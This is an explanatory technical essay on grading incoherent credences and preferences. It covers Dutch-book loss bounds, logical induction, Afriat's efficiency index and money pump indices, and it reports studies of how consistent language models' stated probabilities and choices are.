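Jane's plans can be tested because she has credences in combinations such as "A and B". Many statistical models don't provide such credences. They only predict some quantity, take in new data, and predict it again. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* calls such a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after seeing the new data, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to the possible new data.

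Suppose a model gives a machine part a 0.7 chance of failing. It assigns equal probability to two possible sensor readings, and would change its prediction to 0.6 after one and 0.4 after the other. Its expected later prediction is therefore 0.5, and the total variation distance D between that and its current prediction is 0.2. A bettor can be sure of taking at most D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth, or about 16.7%.

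If the model trades as an agent with a wealth of 1, the bettor reaches this limit with a stake of 0.833. Before the reading, the bettor sells the agent a bet on failure and buys a contract on the bet's later price. After the reading, the bettor uses the payment from that contract to buy a matching bet from the agent.

The stake can't be higher because the protocol limits the agent's liability. The agent's wealth must always cover the most it could owe on all the contracts it has sold, and the contracts it holds don't count towards this amount. After the reading, it has sold a bet that could cost it 0.833, which is all it has. If it could offset the bet it held against the one it had sold, the bettor could raise the stake to 5 and take all the agent's wealth.

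No other set of trades guarantees a loss greater than D/(1 + D). The agent considers each trade fair when making it, so it can lose for certain only if its price for something today differs from the price it expects later. For any collection of contracts, this difference is at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. If the guaranteed loss is L, the agent has at most 1 − L at the end, and the liability condition limits the payoff gap to that amount. Therefore L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

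The formula has the same form as the rate (p₀ − p₁)/(1 + p₀ − p₁), which Schervish and colleagues found for a statistician who buys a bet at p₀ and sells it at p₁. The forms match because both rules require a separate deposit for every contract. Buying at 0.7 and selling at 0.5 takes deposits of 0.7 and 0.5, which total 1.2, so a loss of 0.2 gives a rate of 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167.

A model can have D = 0 and still learn badly. If it now predicts failure with probability 0.5, and will predict 0.9 after one reading and 0.1 after another that is equally likely, its future predictions average 0.5, so it is coherent in the sense that D = 0. A model that will move only to 0.6 or 0.4 is also coherent in this sense. To decide which change is right, we would need the model's present credence that the reading and a failure will both occur, which conditionalization uses.

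D is also hard to measure because each sample of the later predictions requires another update of the model, and a limited number of updates gives a biased estimate. The researchers therefore use the incoherence ratio, which compares the average shift in the model's predictions with how much the shifts vary between simulated updates. The measure of average shift gives only a lower bound on the sure loss, so a small value doesn't rule out a large D.

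One of their experiments shows how this kind of incoherence can harm a model even when no one is betting against it. A model that chooses its own training data looks for the data that will most reduce its uncertainty. To estimate that reduction, it can compare its expected later uncertainty with the uncertainty of either its current prediction or its average later prediction. For a coherent model, the two comparisons agree. The researchers tried both with a simplified regression model that ignores correlations between its parameters. The model chose worse data than random selection would have when it used its current prediction, but did almost as well as an exact Bayesian model when it used its average later prediction.

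A higher incoherence ratio doesn't necessarily mean worse mistakes, however. In a test of eight approximate models, the ratio tracked how far incoherence distorted the estimated value of new data, but the harm from a changed choice depended on how accurate the model was. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet one lost more than eight times as much predictive accuracy from a changed choice as the other.

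## What can be asked of an agent that cannot compute its own incoherence?

The rules that stop an incoherent agent from getting worse all assume that it can find the nearest coherent credences. For a long list of beliefs, no known method does this quickly in every case. One response is to accept the agent's incoherence and track how it shrinks as the agent calculates. Another is to consider only bettors who also have limited computing power.

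### Why coherence is hard to check

The linear program for the distance to coherence has a constraint for every world, and the number of worlds doubles with each logically independent proposition, so forty propositions give about a trillion. A better method might avoid going through them all, but it can help only so much, because deciding whether given probabilities are consistent is NP-complete. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies this problem, which the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed.

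A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) explains that the proof of coherence is a short list of worlds with a weight for each. The list can be short because, by Carathéodory's theorem, any point of a polytope in n dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 of its corners. So if an agent's credences in twenty propositions are coherent, 21 worlds are enough to show it, and checking the list takes only a little arithmetic.

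"Complete" means the problem is also at least as hard as any other in NP. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) shows this with the special case in which every credence is 1. Checking such credences means deciding whether the propositions can all be true together. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe no method solves every instance quickly.

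Incoherence seems to have no equally short proof. A bettor can write down the stakes of a Dutch book in a few lines, but the agent must then check that it would not break even in any of the trillion worlds. Searching for a world where it would can be as hard as satisfiability, so an agent might be unable to tell whether the bets it is offered form a Dutch book.

Column generation makes many large cases manageable, but each step has to find a new world that fits the logical constraints and improves the solution, which is a smaller version of the same hard problem.

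### What a partial check can show

An agent that can't check all its credences can measure the incoherence of a subset. Adding credences never lowers the neutral/sum rate, so the subset's rate is a lower bound on the rate for the whole set.

Suppose an agent with a thousand credences checks two of them and finds that it assigns 0.53 to each of "the bridge will close" and "the bridge will stay open". Its rate for the pair is 0.03, so its rate for all thousand is at least 0.03. If the two credences had been 0.53 and 0.47, the agent would have found no incoherence in the pair, but its rate for all thousand could still have been large.

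The agent can get an upper bound by constructing any coherent assignment and finding the largest gap between it and its own credences. If the largest gap is 0.05, the agent's rate must lie between 0.03 and 0.05. The upper bound is more useful for self-protection. An agent that accepts only bets with a margin of at least 0.05 is safe from Dutch books, but a margin of 0.03 might be too small, so the agent can't work out what margin it needs from partial checks alone.

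### Savage's digit of π

Checking is even harder when the beliefs concern mathematics. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of coherent credences, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but couldn't prove, that any attempt would lead to a paradox.

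Seidenfeld and colleagues review other answers before giving their own. Some philosophers weaken the logical rules that credences must respect, for example by requiring the agent to recognize only relations that depend on words like "and" and "not". But people's actual mistakes needn't follow the boundaries of any such system, and these proposals don't explain how the agent should make decisions.

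The other answer uses an imaginary assistant, whom the statistician I. J. Good called the Statistician's Stooge. Suppose a statistician knows π only to five decimal places. The assistant draws random points in a circle and reports whether each one falls in a certain region, without revealing that the region is an inscribed square. The chance of landing in the square is 2/π, but the statistician doesn't know this and so can have coherent credences about the chance. After ten quadrillion draws, the statistician is more than 99.9 per cent confident that it lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant, who knows the connection with π, can then report with the same confidence that the sixth decimal digit of π is 2.

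The statistician stays coherent only because the assistant hides something the statistician knows how to use. To choose a suitable substitute question, the assistant would need an exact description of what someone does and doesn't know about π, and Seidenfeld and colleagues object that it is unclear how to give one.

### Letting the agent be incoherent

They propose instead to do without the assistant and admit that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent. The agent knows that the chance is 2/π, but spreads its credence over a range of values anyway and updates on the random points by Bayes' rule, as if the value were an ordinary unknown. If it must price a contract that pays 2/π (about 0.6366), its neutral rate of incoherence for that contract is the difference between its price and 2/π.

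An agent that starts with its credence spread evenly from 0 to 1 sets a price of 0.5, which gives a rate of 0.137. After 100 points, its price will typically be off by about 0.05, and after 10,000 points by about 0.005. Seidenfeld and colleagues report that the rate almost surely converges to zero if the agent initially rules out no value, its probabilities for the data given each value are coherent, and those probabilities differ from one value to another. So Bayes' rule can be a good way to learn from calculations even for an agent that starts out incoherent.

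The agent can know that its rate of incoherence will shrink, and roughly how fast, but it can't calculate the current rate because that would require knowing 2/π.

The neutral/sum rate is also an odd measure of how sensible an agent is before it has calculated anything, because on average it is the same for cautious credences as for a random guess. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.1 in each possible value of a distant digit. Its credence in the true value is 0.1 instead of 1, so its rate is 0.9. If it instead picked a digit at random and became certain of it, its rate would be 0 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, which also averages 0.9.

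Squared distance does favor the cautious agent, for whom it is 0.9, over the guesser, for whom it averages 1.8. Since a mathematical question has only one possible answer, the coherent set contains a single point, and squared distance to coherence is the same as the Brier score. Measuring incoherence about mathematics is therefore measuring inaccuracy, and an agent that has not yet calculated the digit can hardly be blamed for all of it.

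### Limiting the bettor

A bettor who also hasn't computed the digit cannot tell which side of a bet against the cautious agent will win. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) bases a standard for credences about mathematics on this idea. Each day the agent states prices for mathematical sentences, while a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proven theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

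The bettors, whom Garrabrant and colleagues call traders, see all the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. They must work out each day's strategy in polynomial time, meaning the time they take on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The amounts they trade must also change continuously with the prices.

The value of a bettor's holdings depends on which unproven sentences are true. A truth assignment is plausible on a given day if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed so far true. The bettor exploits the agent if the value of its holdings, over all days and all plausible assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. An agent is a logical inductor if no such bettor can exploit it.

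Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a bettor buys one bet on it every day. If the sentence joins the list on day 10, the bettor has risked at most 5 by then and gains 0.5 a day afterwards. Its profit grows without limit, so the agent is exploitable. If the agent instead corrected its price on day 11, the bettor's profit would be finite and would not count as exploitation.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can be computed. Their algorithm combines more and more efficient bettors into one large bettor, giving each a budget that limits its losses and giving later ones less weight. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trades can gain almost nothing in any world. Such prices exist because the trades change continuously with prices. If the combined bettor would buy at a low price and sell at a high one, it would do neither at some price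 in between. The algorithm limits the possible gain to a half on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on, so the total stays below 1. If any efficient bettor could exploit the agent, the combined bettor could too, so this limit ensures that no efficient bettor can.

### What logical induction guarantees

The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent. The limiting price is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. For any fixed, finite list of sentences, the distance of the prices from coherence therefore shrinks to zero.

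An agent could achieve that by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input. On day n, the agent prices the three possible outputs for input n, even though running the program on that input might take far longer than n days. The sum of the three prices must approach 1 as n grows. If the sum kept exceeding 1 by some fixed amount, a bettor could repeatedly sell bets on all three outputs, wait for the proofs and collect a profit.

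The result extends to any linear relation among sentences that an efficient program can generate, including the equations and inequalities that define coherence. If no efficient strategy can predict very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 0.1. Under logical induction, an agent should therefore hold the credences with a neutral/sum rate of 0.9 until it can calculate the digit.

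These guarantees place no limit on the agent's incoherence on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. So a logical inductor could set every price to 0 on day 23, or every day for a million years, including the prices of theorems it has already seen. Its L∞ distance on each of those days would be 1.

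Less extreme lapses can also occur. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an agent that, on day 17, assigns probability 0.01 to one sentence and 0.12 to its conjunction with another. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the second number by the first, which gives 1,200 per cent.

There is also no general way to compute how long it takes a theorem's price to settle near 1. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price would always be within that margin of 1. We could then test any sentence by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin and a later day on which the price is outside that margin. A sentence without a proof has a limiting price below 1, so one of the searches would always succeed. We could therefore decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for theories that include ordinary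 arithmetic.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. Their approach replaces coherence with a standard that a computable agent can meet. However, the standard applies to an infinite sequence of credences, so we can't use it to grade the credences an agent has today.

### Bettors who can combine only a few propositions

Dragonevskiy instead limits the bettor, whose books may involve at most k related propositions, with stakes that add up to at most 1. Guaranteed loss equals L∞ distance within each permitted group, so the bettor's best profit equals the largest local violation of coherence. Dragonevskiy doesn't claim that the underlying mathematics is new.

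Suppose five people will each vote yes or no, and an agent has a credence of 0.8, for every pair of them, that the two will vote differently. There are ten pairs, and the bettor's best guaranteed profit depends on how many it may combine:

| Most pairs in one book | Best guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 to 9 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.2 |

Any two of the ten credences are coherent together, but the three credences about any three people are not, because at most two of the three pairs can disagree. A bettor who may use three propositions can sell the agent a bet on each of these pairs that returns a third of a unit if the pair disagrees. The agent pays 0.8 in total and gets back at most 0.667. Among all five people, at most six of the ten pairs can disagree, when the vote splits three to two. If the bettor sells a bet on each of the ten pairs that returns a tenth of a unit, the agent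 again pays 0.8 but gets back at most 0.6.

Books of up to nine pairs reveal no more incoherence than books of three. Whichever pair the bettor leaves out, those two people could vote together, with one of the other three joining them at random and the remaining two voting the other way. Each of the nine other pairs would then disagree with probability 2/3, so a credence of 2/3 in each of those nine disagreements is coherent, and the agent is only 0.133 away from it.

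If the agent lowers all ten credences to 2/3, it will pass every check on nine or fewer pairs and still be incoherent. A bettor who uses all ten can be sure of winning 0.067. Raising k never lowers the bettor's best profit, but a profit that has stayed the same over many values of k may still rise at the next one.

Dragonevskiy shows that, for a fixed k, the number of checks grows only polynomially with the number of propositions. The number can still be large. A thousand propositions contain about 166 million groups of three and more than 8 trillion groups of five, so it helps to check only groups that a known rule of inference connects. The result also assumes that the logical relations within each group are known. Even for a group containing only one mathematical conjecture, finding the coherent credence can be as hard as settling the conjecture.

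Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level of k. This is stronger than the complexity result supports, because an agent that stored a short list of weighted worlds and read all its credences from it would be perfectly coherent about any propositions built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not". The hard task is checking or repairing credences that came from somewhere else, such as evidence or habit.

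Dragonevskiy proves that even a limited repair is worthwhile, because an agent that moves to the nearest credences that pass every check at a given level lowers its Brier score in every world. The earlier proof for full coherence still works, because every world passes all the small checks and so belongs to the set the agent is moving towards. When the agent in the voting example lowers its credences from 0.8 to 2/3, its score falls from 2.80 to 2.44 if the vote splits three to two, and from 4.00 to 3.11 if it splits four to one. Coherent credences of 0.6 would score 2.40 and 2.80 respectively.

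## Can inconsistent preferences be graded in the same way?

Preferences can be inconsistent too. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A, and a trader offers it C in exchange for A and a small fee. The agent accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays a second fee to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A, so it has lost three fees and owns what it started with. Philosophers call this sequence of trades a money pump. It is the counterpart of a Dutch book, and it appears in arguments that capable AI agents will be coherent.

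The agent loses 3 cents if it will pay 1 cent for each exchange, and 300 dollars if it will pay 100 dollars, though its three preferences are the same in both cases. A credence of 0.6 in a proposition fixes the price of a bet, leaving only the stake to be settled, but a preference for C over A doesn't fix a price. Preferences alone can therefore show that a money pump exists, but not how much the agent would lose. Normalization doesn't help, because the loss itself is unknown.

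Economists get round this by studying choices that people make at known prices.

### Choices from a budget

Suppose apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and an agent spends 10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. Later, apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and it spends 10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. At each set of prices, the bundle the agent didn't buy would have cost only 8.

An agent who buys one bundle when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. If the other bundle was cheaper, the preference is strict, assuming the agent always wants more of something and could have spent the difference on it. Here the agent strictly prefers each bundle to the other.

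The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out this and longer cycles of the same kind. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle x to bundle y, the agent must not have bought y when x was strictly cheaper.

Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, is the counterpart of de Finetti's. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as everything the agent could have afforded instead. As Andrews sets it out, the link between the two is a set of numbers. Let xₜ be the bundle bought at prices pₜ, and write pₜ·x for the cost of bundle x at those prices. GARP holds exactly when there are utilities uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

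uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

The number λₜ is the value of an extra unit of money at purchase t. Given numbers uₜ and λₜ that satisfy the inequalities, let the utility of any bundle x be the smallest of the amounts uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all purchases t. The inequalities ensure that each purchase xₜ gets exactly the utility uₜ. A bundle that costs no more than xₜ at prices pₜ cannot get more than uₜ, because the term for purchase t is at most uₜ. So the agent could not have done better within its budget.

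### Afriat's efficiency index

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so in 1973 Afriat proposed a grade, the critical cost efficiency index. It uses a share e between 0 and 1, and a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost at most e times what the agent spent. Lowering e removes comparisons until no violation is left. The index is the highest e that leaves no violation, or the limit of such values if there is no highest. In the example, each bundle cost 8 when the agent spent 10 on the other, so the index is 0.8.

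*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) explains what such a number means. If the index is e, then for any fraction below e, some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as every bundle that cost no more than that fraction of what the agent spent on that purchase. This is an approximate form of Afriat's theorem.

For the apples and loaves, one such utility function scores a bundle of a apples and b loaves as the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b. Both purchases score 8. At the first prices a bundle costs 2a + b, so anything that costs 8 or less scores at most 8, and the same is true at the second prices. But with the full 10, the agent could have scored 10 at the first prices by buying 2.5 apples and 5 loaves.

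Polisson and Quah also interpret the index in terms of cost. Under this utility function, the agent could have reached a score of 8 by spending 8 instead of 10, a saving of 20 per cent. Whichever well-behaved utility function we attribute to the agent, it could have saved about 20 per cent or more on at least one purchase and still reached the same utility.

### Measuring the money pump

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) grades the same violations by the money a trader could extract. Suppose the trader has a stock of both bundles. At the first prices, the trader sells the agent 4 apples and 2 loaves for 10 and buys 2 apples and 4 loaves in the market for 8. At the second prices, the trader sells the agent 2 apples and 4 loaves for 10 and buys 4 apples and 2 loaves in the market for 8. The trader now has the original stock and a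 profit of 4. The money pump index is this profit divided by the 20 the agent spent, which is 0.2.

In general, for a cycle of purchases x₁, …, xₘ, each revealed preferred to the next and the last to the first, the index is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₘ·(xₘ − x₁)] ÷ [p₁·x₁ + … + pₘ·xₘ].

Prices indicate how strong a preference is, which the ordering alone does not. Kader (2026) explains in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* that an agent that buys one bundle when another is 2 cheaper implicitly values the first at least 2 more than the second. In the example, the agent values each bundle at least 2 more than the other.

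A long list of purchases may contain many cycles, and Echenique and colleagues suggest taking the mean or median over all of them. With 26 purchases there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues showed in a comment, also titled *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, that calculating either average is computationally hard. Kader estimates both by sampling, using a random ordering of the purchases to generate a manageable set of cycles and weights to correct for short cycles turning up more often.

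Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, instead let the trader rearrange all the purchases at once, delivering every bundle when the agent wants it but buying the same bundles at whichever observed prices make the total cheapest. They call the greatest possible profit the total money pump and prove that it equals the least utility the agent could have wasted. This result is the closest analogue for preferences to the equality between guaranteed loss and distance to coherence.

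The example shows why. If we measure utility in money, a purchase is worth its utility minus its price. Let d be the amount by which the agent values 4 apples and 2 loaves above 2 apples and 4 loaves. At the first prices, switching to the other bundle would have saved 2 in money and lost d in utility, so the agent wasted at least 2 − d. At the second prices it wasted at least 2 + d. The total waste is therefore at least 4, the trader's profit, whatever d is. Under the utility function that scores both bundles at 8, the agent wastes exactly 4.

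Measuring utility in money makes the standard stricter than GARP, because an extra unit of money must then be worth the same at every purchase. Polisson and Quah give the case of a consumer who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. At the first prices, the second bundle cost more than the consumer spent, so GARP holds. Yet the consumer spent 10 in total and could have bought the same two bundles for 8 by buying the larger one at the lower prices. Buying more at the higher prices is not irrational if the second purchase was for a festival.

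### What the indices leave out

*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes Afriat's index as the most common measure of how close choices come to perfect rationality. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, thinks most of its users misread it, commonly by saying that someone with an index of 0.8 wastes 20 per cent of their income. In one of Echenique's examples, a consumer buys two bundles, costing 1 each. The second bundle would have cost 0.5 at the first prices, and the first would have cost 0.8 at the second prices. The index is 0.8, because removing the weaker comparison is enough to break the cycle. But the consumer could have bought both bundles for 1.3 instead of 2, a saving of 35 per cent.

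The index also does not depend on how often the agent is inconsistent. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes and make ten purchases. Alice follows one set nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates. Both have an index of 0.8. Similarly, the L∞ distance for credences stayed at 0.1 when an agent repeated a mistake. The total money pump behaves more like the L1 distance, coming to 6 per cent of Alice's spending and 30 per cent of Bob's. The Houtman–Maks index also separates them, since it depends on how many purchases we must discard to make the rest consistent, which is one for Alice and five for Bob.

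Another example is meant to show that a consumer with less stable tastes can score higher. One consumer splits the budget evenly between two goods, then evenly between two others. A second consumer spends everything on one good, then everything on another. With the prices Echenique chose, their indices are about 0.42 and 0.5. Yet the second consumer's tastes have moved further, by 1.41 against 1, measured by the straight-line distance between their budget shares before and after the change. This example is less convincing than Alice and Bob because it depends on the choice of distance, which Echenique grants is arbitrary. Under the L1 distance, the two consumers have moved equally far, since both shifted their whole budget to different goods.

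Scores also depend on the budgets. In another of Echenique's examples, an agent with two conflicting sets of tastes scores 0.2 on one pair of budgets and shows no violation on another, though the two pairs differ only in which good is cheap. Nobody has a principled threshold for a good score. The economist Hal Varian proposed 0.95 "for sentimental reasons", borrowing the number from the usual level of statistical significance.

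Money pump indices have a different weakness. They can jump when an agent's purchases change only slightly. Suppose apples and loaves both cost 1, and an agent buys 10 apples. The price of apples then falls to 0.2, and the agent buys 10 loaves. The loaves would also have cost 10 the first time, and the apples would have cost only 2 the second time. These choices violate GARP, with a money pump index of 8/20, or 0.4. If the agent had bought 10.01 loaves instead, they would have cost more than the 10 it spent the first time, so there would be no violation and the index would be 0.

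| Purchases | Efficiency index | Money pump index | Total money pump as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 apples and 2 loaves, then 2 apples and 4 loaves | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Echenique's consumer who could have saved 35 per cent | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The festival | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 apples, then 10 loaves | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 apples, then 10.01 loaves | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Afriat's index changes smoothly, but it misses the violation. The loaves cost exactly the whole budget the first time, so any e below 1 removes that comparison, and the index is 1. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which Afriat's index is 1 and the money pump index is as close to 1 as one likes, so the first indicates perfect consistency and the second almost total loss. The total money pump avoids both problems in the table, but only by also counting the festival as a fault.

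### How consistent are people?

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of supermarket scanner data from 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated GARP, but most violations were small. The index centred on about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 of an average monthly bill of $213. Kader's sampling method gives a mean of 0.0607 for the same households, compared with 0.0610 for the original method, which covered only cycles of up to four purchases.

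They also tested whether errors in the recorded prices could account for the losses, and could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. This is weak evidence of rationality, because the test rejects that hypothesis too rarely, as they acknowledge, and it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household at every purchase.

Laboratory experiments control the prices. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a large one in which each person made 25 decisions. Each time, a computer drew a random budget line, and the participant divided tokens between a red and a blue account along that line. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. The association remained after the researchers allowed for several other differences between households, but it doesn't show that consistency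 made anyone richer.

### How consistent are language models?

The first test of this kind on a language model is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 tasks. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods, which were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set 100 times and gave similar tasks to 347 people.

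| Average efficiency index | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices stated the other way round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven options to choose from | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

Under the standard wording, which told the model how many units one point would buy, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people. When Chen and colleagues instead stated how many points one unit cost, its scores fell sharply, though the budgets were the same. Its scores also fell when it had to pick from a list of eleven options on the budget line. People's scores dropped too, but by less.

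An agent can get a high index by following a simple rule. One that always spends 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1 because its choices maximize the product of the two quantities. Chen and colleagues' estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 wasn't simply following this rule, since it shifted its spending towards the cheaper good. But its low scores under the other wordings show that its near-perfect index reflected how it behaved in one format rather than a stable set of preferences.

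Most later studies test the axioms of expected utility theory directly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested four of them using choices between gambles. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two gambles, and transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble leave their order unchanged. Andrews reports that violations were widespread, but that models that used more reasoning complied markedly better. Andrews also reports that Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models largely satisfied the axioms, but that Ajayi and colleagues found substantial incoherence when they stress-tested that claim in 2026.

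Results on transitivity alone look better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored it from 0 to 1 and found values from 0.957, for a small Qwen model, to 1.000, for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. Models scored lowest on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the choice between two options not depend on the other options available. Some models also favoured an option for its position in the list, even when the options were nearly identical. Gemma 4, one of the models most affected by position, scored 0.122 on the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

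*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility rankings to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes in four domains, including religion and public policy. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. However, the paper is mainly about a gap between these utilities and how the models behave.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports less favourable results. It tested five models on twelve sets of moral dilemmas each, which varied in severity and in the order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. In only 8 did the model also favour one side of each pair at least nine times in ten. No model's choices fitted a ranking in all twelve sets. These results are compatible with the high transitivity scores, because one cycle makes a whole set fail but hardly lowers a score averaged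 over many triples of options.

The last four sets of results don't measure how much the inconsistency would cost. A transitivity score of 0.957 shows that cycles are rare, but a trader could gain more from a rare cycle between outcomes the model cares about a great deal than from many cycles between outcomes it values almost equally. To measure the cost, researchers would have to ask what the model would pay for each swap, or give it budgets.

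### Training against inconsistency

Andrews proposes training models with Afriat's index. A program generates budget problems, the model answers them, and training penalizes it by 1 minus the index. Nobody has to label the right answers, because only the model's consistency counts. The index can miss a violation when another bundle costs exactly the whole budget, but this almost never happens with random prices. Andrews suggests keeping the model in one role within each batch, because there is no reason for a grocery shopper and a pension fund to share a utility function. This matters in practice, since Wen found in 2025 that assigning models specialist roles made them violate GARP more often. The same problem should also appear in several wordings, so that the penalty covers the kind of lapse GPT-3.5 showed.

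Andrews prefers Afriat's index to the money pump indices because it is continuous in the model's choices. Its drawback as a training signal is that improving one comparison in a cycle may leave the penalty unchanged if another comparison determines the index, and Bob's penalty would be no larger than Alice's. The proposal is also untested in this form. The closest result Andrews cites is from Aguiar and Kashaev, who trained a forecasting model on artificial data that satisfied GARP and found that it then predicted consumers' choices much better. A model with a perfect index may still be maximizing a terrible utility function, so Andrews intends the penalty only as a supplement to other training.

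A model could also pass separate tests of its credences and its preferences without combining the two properly. Suppose an agent can buy two kinds of contract, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it stays dry. When rain contracts cost 2 and dry ones cost 1, it spends 10 on 4 rain contracts and 2 dry ones. Later, when the prices are reversed, it spends 100 on 20 rain contracts and 40 dry ones. These choices satisfy GARP because the second purchase would have cost more than 10 at the first prices. But if the agent values each extra unit of money no more than the last, it would buy more rain contracts at twice the price of dry ones only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. The first purchase therefore implies a credence in rain of at least 2/3, while the second, by the same reasoning, implies one of at most 1/3, so no single credence fits both.

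In 2015 the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition under which one set of credences and one such utility function can explain a list of purchases like these. Andrews turns this condition into an index by counting one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being shrunk to a fraction e of its size. The index for the rain contracts is 0.5, because each purchase contains one payoff twice as large as the other. Afriat's index for the same contracts is 1. Andrews knows of no study that has applied such a test to a language model.

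## How incoherent are the probabilities that language models state?

To measure how incoherent a model's preferences are, researchers have to put it in situations where it trades or spends. Incoherence in credences is easier to measure, because a language model will usually give a probability when asked. Researchers can treat its probabilities for related events as betting prices, even if the events are years away.

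### Fourteen questions about one stock

Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago tested fifteen models this way in a preprint from September 2026. They drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day. They gave the model a stock's last 60 daily returns, in units of their standard deviation, and asked it to forecast the next one. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

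The score is the neutral/sum rate, the guaranteed loss per unit of total stake, which equals the L∞ distance to coherence. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average score, 0.0021, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199. In the simplest case, a model that scores 0.199 gives about 0.7 both to an event and to its complement, and one that scores 0.0021 gives about 0.502 to each. Mistral Small 3.2 was not much more coherent than a model that answered 0.5 to every question, which would score 0.25 because its probabilities for the four ranges would add up to 2.

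GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was small, but rounding alone doesn't explain it. Rounding to four decimal places can produce a score of at most 0.00005, and the model's score was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The forecasts of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, used earlier to illustrate the linear program, have a score of 0.0111. That is about five times GPT-OSS-120B's average, and Mistral Small 3.2's average is about eighteen times the score of those forecasts.

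The more coherent models were also more accurate. Ranking the fifteen models by incoherence gives nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The Brier scores range only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differ significantly in incoherence but only 32 in accuracy.

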